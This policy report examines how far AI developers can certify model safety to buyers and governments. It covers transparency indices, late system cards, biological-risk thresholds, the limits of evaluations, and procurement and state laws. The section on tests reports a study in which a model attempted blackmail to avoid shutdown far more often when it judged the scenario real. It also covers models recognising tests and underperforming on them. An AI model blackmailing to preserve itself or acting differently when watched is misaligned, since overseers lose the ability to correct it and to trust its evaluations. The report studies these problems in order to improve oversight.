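In a June 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Allan Friedman and Nick Leiserson, the former officials who defended the Common Form, argued that the G7 list cannot serve as a minimum standard because it is presented as "not mandatory". They also argued that entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently, and objected that the agencies had built the list without the broad participation from industry and other users that the US government had in its work on SBOMs.

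Their alternative starts with a shorter core list of names, versions, hashes, licences and suppliers. They expect many of the largest developers to withhold the origins of their training data as trade secrets. They want the AIBOM to record such gaps as "known unknowns", much as CISA wants suppliers to explain empty SBOM fields.

The shorter list would be easier to complete, but it leaves out intended uses and safeguards until experts agree on how to describe them, and it only links to evaluation reports. Under either list, a developer could produce a complete AIBOM while keeping the safety information in a separate document, however poor that document was.

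### How much the leading developers disclose

That separate document is usually a model card or system card. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) systematically compares what developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, on topics ranging from training data to how people use the finished model. One question is whether the company names the outside testers who examined its model before release.

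The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports about themselves. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, and this raised the average score by almost ten points.

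The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The table shows how much six companies disclosed on selected topics, as a percentage of the available points.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | IBM | Meta | OpenAI | xAI | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquired training data | 25 | 33 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 0 | 31 |
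| Computing power used | 0 | 11 | 100 | 22 | 0 | 11 | 26 |
| Capabilities | 25 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Risks | 60 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 32 |
| Safeguards in the model | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 37 |
| Rules for users | 100 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 69 |

Companies disclosed most about the rules their customers must follow and least about how they built the product. Anthropic and OpenAI did relatively well on risks and safeguards. However, no company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which a buyer would need to know to rule out the cheating that Luck and colleagues demonstrated. No company published enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its safeguard tests, either.

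The average had been 58 a year earlier, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the fall as a decline in openness. Part of the fall comes from a harder test. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made several others stricter and left nine unchanged. But IBM and Writer raised their scores on the new questions, so the harder test does not explain the whole fall. Some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

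The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

A high score does not mean that a model is safe or that the company's disclosures are true. IBM may have found openness easier because it was selling fairly small models, while the companies competing to build the most powerful ones keep their methods secret. The scores cover models from the first half of 2025, and the leading laboratories have since replaced theirs.

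### What companies promised

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compares the conduct of 16 companies with the eight safety commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023. The researchers turned each commitment into specific tests of public behaviour. For instance, to judge whether a company empowered its safety team, they looked for evidence that the team existed and had adequate resources or authority. Where a test concerned a particular model, they used the company's main model at the end of 2024.

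OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might have good reasons not to publish its defences. The researchers initially disagreed on many scores because the commitments were ambiguous, much as the phrase "good-faith effort" is in the Common Form.

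The most recent grades come from the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel judged companies' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute reported that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models improved. These grades are a poor measure of documentation, however, because the panel also considered matters such as military contracts.

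### Late and missing system cards

A card helps a buyer most when it arrives with the model. Several companies have missed that moment, and their explanations differ:

- **OpenAI's Deep Research.** OpenAI released this research tool in early 2025 and published its system card weeks later.
- **Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google released the model in March 2025 without a card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) in April that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google published a report later that month, which critics found short on detail. It regarded the release as a "preview" and planned one detailed report per model family, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).
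- **OpenAI's GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released it in April 2025 with no system card. A spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model".
- **Meta's Llama 4.** Meta published a model card but no technical report, according to Stanford HAI.
- **xAI's Grok 4.** xAI released the model in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests and did not answer questions from Fortune (2025) about whether a card existed. It published one in August.

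In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control. The group thought this might violate California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation is more serious than the 2025 cases because it concerns a legal duty as well as a promise.

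In 2025, Google and OpenAI both explained missing model cards by how they had classified the releases. A company that promises a card for each major release can keep its promise without publishing one if it decides that a release is a preview or not a frontier model. Defence contractors could similarly improve their scores by choosing which computers to count. There is a fair argument for the exemption, because a minor model may add no new danger and a full evaluation is expensive. But many people used these models, and buyers had no way to check the developer's judgement that a card was unnecessary.

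The delays do not prove that the companies skipped their tests, and Google said it had completed its own. But when a card is late, early customers do not have the results, and outsiders have no chance to object before the release.

### Who writes, who reads, and what an omission costs

| | SBOM | AIBOM | Model card or system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | The supplier, usually with a scanning tool | The developer, or anyone with a tool that reads the model's page | The developer, in its own words |
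| Who reads it | Security staff with tools to search it | Researchers so far, with little evidence of regular use by buyers | Researchers, journalists and campaigners, with little evidence about purchasing staff |
| What an omission costs | Usually nothing, but the FDA can refuse a medical device | Usually nothing | Usually criticism in the press |

How the document is filled in matters because scanning tools can improve. A better scanner could find a copied component that today's tools miss. But no scanner can work out a model's intended use or safety risk from its files, so these fields will stay empty unless the developer runs tests and writes up the results.

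A buyer can search AIBOMs for a dataset or base model, much as agencies can search SBOMs for a flawed component. This would be useful if someone discovered that a dataset was poisoned. A buyer can't search statements about a model's limitations in the same way, so someone has to read them and decide whether they matter for the intended use.

Being public gives system cards one advantage over the Common Form. Journalists noticed within days that Google's card was missing, but outsiders could not notice a missing form because CISA kept the signed forms in a closed repository.

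Publishers face little penalty for leaving information out of an AIBOM. The Hugging Face study found 26,300 models with more than 100 downloads each whose AIBOMs listed no licence. Large developers can even save money by not describing their training data. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from doing so, since a list of sources could help a plaintiff.

Customers could change this by asking for more disclosure. The three most transparent companies in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers and security teams can demand answers before signing a contract. The link between selling to businesses and transparency is only a correlation among 13 companies, and one company that refused to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms focused on business customers.

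## Why is a safety evaluation harder to certify than a development practice?

A development practice usually leaves records that an auditor can check, whereas a safety claim is a conclusion the developer draws from tests. An auditor may be able to confirm every test score but not the conclusion. The score can depend on the test setup, and the tested version may differ from the one customers use. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and the test may be a poor guide to real harm. Developers can still make definite statements about how they tested, which an auditor could check.

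### Two statements

Suppose a software company attests, "We scan our code for flaws before every release." If it made 40 releases last year, an auditor can ask for 40 scan reports and compare their dates with the release dates. A missing report would cast serious doubt on the statement.

Suppose an AI developer attests, "This model does not give meaningful help with biological weapons." The developer can't point to a record that shows this, so it has to argue from test scores and decide how much help is "meaningful".

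| | "We scan our code before every release" | "This model does not give meaningful help with biological weapons" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What the company did | What the model would do for people who have not used it yet |
| Evidence | Scan reports and release dates | Test scores and experts' opinions |
| What would show it is false | One release without a scan | A user who got such help, if anyone found out |
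| What makes it out of date | A change in the company's practice | A change in the model, its safeguards or users' skill |

This comparison is unfair to AI in one respect. The Common Form did not require software companies to prove that their products had no exploitable flaws. They could rarely have done so, because scanners can miss flaws. The difficulty comes from promising an outcome, which AI developers do because buyers and governments want to know what a model can do.

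### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. This is a much narrower claim than "no meaningful help", since Anthropic already treated the previous version, Mythos 5.1, as having CB-1 abilities.

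Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence from the system card. Teams used the model to work on two scientific problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

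The time savings suggest that the model helps experts a great deal, but the feasibility scores suggest that the resulting plans would mostly fail, so Anthropic had to weigh one against the other. Mowshowitz agreed with its conclusion but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

The card for Mythos 5.1 shows why that question is hard to answer. The model passed Anthropic's threshold for notable ability on two automated tests relevant to CB-2, one on designing RNA sequences and one on predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient, so it relied on the weaknesses that human experts reported, such as a lack of original ideas and overly optimistic plans.

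On a scale from 0 to 4, two of the three chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the 5.1 card, agrees that the model probably had not reached CB-2. It also notes that the whole judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings, though it had given outsiders access for other risks.

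Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its safety policy. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had already described the CB-2 decision as much less clear than for earlier models. An auditor could confirm that the experts gave these ratings and that Anthropic followed its own procedure. It would be harder to confirm that the model is below the threshold, because no published figure defines the threshold.

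Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 stronger safeguards than its weaker models before it had a clear answer, although it had judged both to be below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that laboratories add warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles a model removes for a weapon maker. This would give a signer something more specific to confirm, but somebody would still have to judge whether a model had removed an obstacle.

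### Results depend on the setup

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test and verified the result. A signed record of either score would be accurate.

Biology test results can also change when the test software is updated. Anthropic recently updated the software for one of its virology tests, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old software, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 under the new software. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and every score was far above the experts' average of 0.221. Still, a rule based on which model scored higher would have given a different answer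 after the update.

Large changes in an evaluation's setup can have large effects on its results. In the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 normally had two hours of computer time and a budget of one million tokens. When Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts, it improved on every measure. The outside review argues that the normal budget was too small. It estimates that the human specialists in the comparison had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, though the prices it quotes imply 6 to 15 times ($300 to $750 of a specialist's time against $50 of tokens).

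A developer's incentive to raise a model's score depends on what the score is for. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent in one setup and 100 in another. The developer gains from finding the second setup if it is advertising the model's abilities, but from settling for the first if it wants to show that the model is not dangerous. A low score on a dangerous task therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried to raise it. Anthropic admits that getting the most scientific help out of its models is "challenging and error-prone", even for experienced researchers. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, the teams also had significant trouble with the tools around the model, which may have lowered their results.

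### The tested version may not be the one in use

For most of its expert testing of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model with the safety training removed. This was sensible because the normal model refuses many questions about weapons and would have looked less capable than it was. But Anthropic suspected that some of the weaknesses the experts found were more pronounced in this version than in the finished model. Those weaknesses were its main reason for judging the model to be below CB-2. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the finished model and kept its verdict, with modestly less confidence.

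The product also includes whatever the developer puts around the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, whereas organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A claim about what "the model" will do therefore has to specify which product it covers.

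Safeguards can change after they are tested. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and by early August had cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 per cent, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it continued to bar riskier subjects such as virology. The change may well have been right, but a buyer relying on a June test would have had results for an old configuration.

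Safeguards are sometimes switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that filters meant to catch weapons-related requests were inactive for contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report and downgraded a verdict it had published in February.

The mismatch can also make a product look less safe than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious security tasks less often than any other model in the comparison, but the company ran those tests without the extra safeguards in customers' versions.

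A dispute over election information shows how hard such differences are to settle afterwards. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots before the US midterm elections, and NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). In October, 14 per cent of all answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, as were one in three of Claude's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. If so, the missing safeguards do not explain the errors. But a reader cannot tell who is right without a record of which version produced each answer.

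### Models may recognise a test

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency exposed Volkswagen for selling diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial and the model was trained on a lot of text about AI testing.

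In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic measured how much a model's behaviour can differ depending on whether it concludes that it is being tested. They placed models in an invented company where an executive was about to shut the model down, and gave the model information it could use for blackmail. In one version, they told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs where its written reasoning concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it concluded that it was in a test.

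The scenario was contrived, and the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so the comparison does not prove that the conclusion caused the behaviour. But a developer that tested only in obviously artificial situations could have reported a rate about one eighth as high.

Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". That passage concerns misbehaviour by the model itself, but a model that recognised a test of dangerous knowledge could also hold back. The version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though leftover safety training is a more likely cause than test recognition. Anthropic believes the effect did not change its conclusions.

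Repeating the test does not solve this problem. Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because smoke does not change when it is measured. A second evaluator who asks a model the same kind of questions may see the same misleading behaviour, and the matching results would look like confirmation. Checking conversations with real users would help, but a buyer needs the claim before those conversations happen.

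### A test may not predict harm

Researchers cannot ethically test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, so they use safer proxy tasks that they hope will predict the dangerous one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high scores on written biology questions lead to success in a real laboratory.

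Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Everyone worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy, three steps that together resemble making a dangerous virus.

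| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI users grew cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. By then, leading models were outscoring experts on some written biology tests, so a developer that relied on those tests alone would have overestimated how much its model helped beginners.

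The trial does not show that the models were safe. So few people finished that the study had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer could accurately report "no significant difference", which a reader could easily mistake for "no help". The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. CB-2 concerns skilled teams, so the trial provides little evidence about Mythos 5.2 in any case.

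Proxies can also fail in ways that only a specialist would notice. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic wrote that the automatic grading may pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject some that would. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future cards.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop several of these tests, thinks the problem is worse in biology than in computer security. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that experts had described in advance the milestones that would make a model useful for cyberattacks, whereas in biology policymakers may not know what should count as dangerous.

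### What a clean result allows

A model that refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test could still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability *p* on each request, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3,000. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. Any higher rate would make a result with no failures even less likely, so 0.1 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this bound.

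| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | about 10 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

An evaluation with no failures in 3,000 trials cannot support a promise of fewer than about 1,000 failures per million similar requests, and popular models receive many millions of requests. The true failure rate may be far lower, or zero.

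The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the developer wrote 100 requests and reworded each one 30 times, the model's answers to the 30 versions would tend to agree. If they always agreed, the test would be worth only 100 trials, and the bound would rise to about 3 per cent. Attackers look for wording that works instead of sending typical requests, and they try again when it fails. With a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

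An auditor checking 40 scan reports has none of these difficulties, because the claim covers only those 40 releases and the auditor can look at them all.

### Choosing which results to report

The clearest evidence that developers publish their favourable results selectively comes from LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4, though LMArena disputed parts of the paper. Meta promoted the ranking of an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the version it released to the public. The released version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

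This contest measured popularity, not safety, and a developer has more to lose from misreporting a dangerous ability. But the same method would work on a safety test, as in the earlier example of a hacking test run 20 times.

A developer can have a good reason to change a measure. Anthropic began reporting two new measures on the RNA test after finding that they showed differences between recent models more clearly. It kept using the old ones to decide whether a model had reached its thresholds for notable capability. Readers could follow the change only because Anthropic chose to explain it. If a developer drops a test without comment, or never mentions one that went badly, outsiders may have no way to notice.

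### Do the standards give a signer anything definite?

NIST published an AI supplement to the SSDF, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. It recommends, among other things, that developers check training data for tampering, protect model weights from theft and include AI models in their security testing. A company could attest to these practices much as suppliers attested to those in the Common Form, which did not include them because CISA had released it four months earlier.

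The supplement does not define how much help with a weapon is too much, how many trials are enough or what score a model must stay below. An executive could truthfully sign that the company had tested its model for dangerous behaviour even if the model had failed.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, goes further in one way, because outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. But the standard covers how an organisation manages AI, such as whether it assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them. A buyer could not learn from the certificate whether Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2. No technical standard appears to set a pass mark for such a claim.

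### What a developer could sign

The best reply to all this is that a developer can make firm promises about its testing even if it cannot make them about its model. An executive could sign, for example, that:

- the company ran a named set of tests on a model with a given hash, using a stated setup and budget;
- it has published the result of every run, including those that went badly;
- the safeguards described in the card were active for all users, apart from listed exceptions;
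- it will repeat the tests if it changes the model or its safeguards.

These are claims about conduct, like the scanning claim, and each should leave records. The contractors' conversations show how useful such records could be. A company can check its logs to see whether the filters were on, and Anthropic was able to count the affected exchanges. If a company had signed a statement that the filters covered everyone, an auditor with access to the logs could have shown that it was false. A promise that nobody got help with a weapon from those 133 million exchanges would be much harder to check.

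Process claims would also partly solve the problem of differing setups and versions, since the reader would know which model the developer tested, with what tools and how many times. They would help less when a model recognizes that it is being tested. An honest developer can run every promised test, report all the results and still be wrong about the model because it behaved unusually well during the tests.

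The value of such a promise to a buyer therefore depends on how good the tests are. In computer security, testers can ask a model to break into a realistic copy of a network and see whether it succeeds, so a certified record that it failed is fairly strong evidence. In biology, the record might show that a handful of experts found a model's plans unconvincing. An auditor can certify that the experts gave this opinion, but the buyer still has to decide whether to trust it.

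## What must AI suppliers certify to governments today?

No US federal rule requires an AI developer to certify that its model is safe. Agencies that buy a chatbot must request the developer's model card or similar documents. GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, has had a contract clause since October 2026 in which the seller makes several promises about the model. These rules mostly concern political neutrality, accuracy and the protection of government data. California and the European Union require the largest developers to document their safety work, and both can fine a company for misleading statements about it.

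### What agencies must request

The White House (2025) announced two OMB memoranda on AI in April 2025. Neither requires suppliers to sign a statement about how their models behave. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), or M-25-21, covers agencies' own use of AI. An agency with a "high-impact" system, such as one that helps decide who receives benefits, must test it before use, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it. M-25-22 covers purchasing. It directs agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing what they buy and that stop vendors from training models on non-public government data without consent.

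The duty to request documents came on 11 December 2025, in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04. It implements an order that President Trump signed in July 2025 against "woke AI", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. An agency that wants to buy a language model must request four things from the vendor:

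1. an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
2. model, system or data cards;
3. guides or tutorials for users;
4. a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles, which can be an ordinary email inbox.

OMB set no minimum contents for the cards. It noted that they often summarise the training process, the risks the developer found and the model's test scores. It also noted that few vendors produce all three types of card. A vendor could probably satisfy the request with a card that contains very little information.

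Agencies may ask for more, including the methods and results of bias tests, the standing instructions the developer gives the model, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign regulator. But OMB told them to limit these extra requests to matters directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality. So an agency will learn how a model did on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge only if the developer chose to include the results in the model card.

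Many agencies also buy models through resellers or inside larger products. The vendor answering the request then did not write the card, and OMB acknowledged that the agency may get only what the developer is willing to share. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them.

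Russell Vought signed M-26-04 six weeks before he withdrew the software attestation rule as a burdensome exercise in paperwork. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because developers already publish model cards, so agencies are asking for documents that mostly exist. The software rule required a new form from each supplier. M-26-04 will also lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

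### GSA's contract clause

GSA published a first draft of its AI clause in March 2026 and a much less strict one in June. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI capabilities in general and would have let the government use a contractor's system for "any lawful Government purpose". The June version dropped that licence, excused contractors from documenting trade secrets and gave them a chance to fix problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

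The final text took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations before formally changing them. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes it as policy until GSA either rescinds it or completes a formal rule, and no dates for the rule are known. The clause is in a stronger position than the Common Form was because it is already contract language, but GSA could still withdraw it without asking Congress or waiting for public comment.

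Under the clause, the contractor promises to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also tell the government within seven days of any material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. This duty matters because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. If an agency had bought Claude Fable 5 under the clause, for example, Anthropic would have had to decide whether loosening the model's biology safeguards was a material weakening or just a correction of filters that blocked too much.

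Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists further duties. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and be able to show that it complied, partly through attestations from its subcontractors. On this point the AI clause is broader than the Common Form, from which OMB had exempted the makers of software components. GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the large catalogue of standing contracts that agencies across the government use.

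The government can run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend the model at any time. If the government terminates a contract because the supplier broke the terms, the supplier may owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25 per cent of the affected order.

The right to test improves on the Common Form because an agency can test a chatbot itself, whereas it could not inspect a software company's development process. But agencies may not use the right, since few of them questioned the software forms they collected. They would also need to decide what counts as a failure. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law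 at George Washington University, welcomed GSA's decision to cut most references to "unbiased AI principles", a requirement she considered technically and contractually unworkable. GSA kept one reference, and contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request.

### Defence rules

In December 2025, Congress told the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). The department must develop a framework covering threats such as poisoned training data, tampering and model theft, then impose it on contractors through its purchasing rules. The most capable systems would need protection similar to that of national security systems.

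A contractor could attest to most of this the way suppliers did with the Common Form, because it concerns how a company guards its models and data rather than what a model will do for a user.

No such requirements appear to be in force. Congress set no deadline for them and asked only for a progress report by 16 June 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes. It also told the department to build on CMMC as far as feasible. Four weeks after the progress report was due, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments central to CMMC. A separate review of AI security practices was due at the end of August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article.

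One defence rule concerns a model's origin, which suppliers can confirm fairly easily. Section 1532 of the same Act bans the department from using or buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and certain countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

OMB exempted national security systems from M-26-04 but encouraged their owners to follow it. In October 2026 the Pentagon's contracting policy office sent its purchasing leaders guidance supporting the truthfulness and neutrality principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI added no certification requirement. Under the order, agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework through which developers could work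 with the government before releasing a model, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

The department can also exclude an AI supplier without showing that the supplier made a false statement. It removed Anthropic from its supply chain after a public dispute, and a federal appeals court backed the decision by reading a supply chain security law broadly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

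### The AI rules beside the Common Form

| | Common Form | Documents under M-26-04 | GSA's AI clause | Defence section 1513 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Optional since January | In force until December 2027 | In force since 19 October, formal rule pending | Law passed, no requirements yet |
| What does the supplier claim? | It follows listed development practices | Whatever the developer wrote in its card | It makes "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and protects government data | Probably that it guards its models and data |
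| Who signs? | The chief executive or an authorised employee | Nobody signs the card, though the vendor signs the contract | The contractor, by accepting the contract | Undecided |
| What evidence? | None required | Test scores if the card has them, and more on request | Documents and testing methods on request, and subcontractors' attestations | Undecided |
| Who checks? | Nobody routinely | The buying agency | The buying agency, which may test the model | Undecided, possibly CMMC assessors |
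| What if it is false? | Possible prosecution or a False Claims Act suit, and loss of sales | The same, and termination if the vendor refuses to correct a breach | The same, and suspension at any time | Undecided |

The model card has no warning about prosecution, but that makes little legal difference, because the criminal law cited on the Common Form covers a vendor's lies to an agency with or without a warning. The warning was mainly useful for making the signer stop and think, and nobody signs a model card.

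### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies whether or not a government is the customer. It covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how capable the model is, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

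These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. By the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. Google and xAI released models in 2025 before the safety documents were ready, and would now risk a penalty for doing so.

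SB 53 also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This standard is stricter than the Common Form's "to the best of my knowledge", because an executive who sincerely believed something without checking it might fail the reasonableness test.

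However, the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and if the model contributes in particular ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. A false claim about a chatbot's accuracy would not meet this definition.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. Nobody has to sign the documents, and no outside auditor has to check them. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers but, unlike the False Claims Act, doesn't give them a share of the money recovered. The duty to follow a published framework also gives a company a reason to write a loose one. A developer can change a promise it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within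 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The main differences are a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, higher penalties for repeat violations and a new state office to oversee developers.

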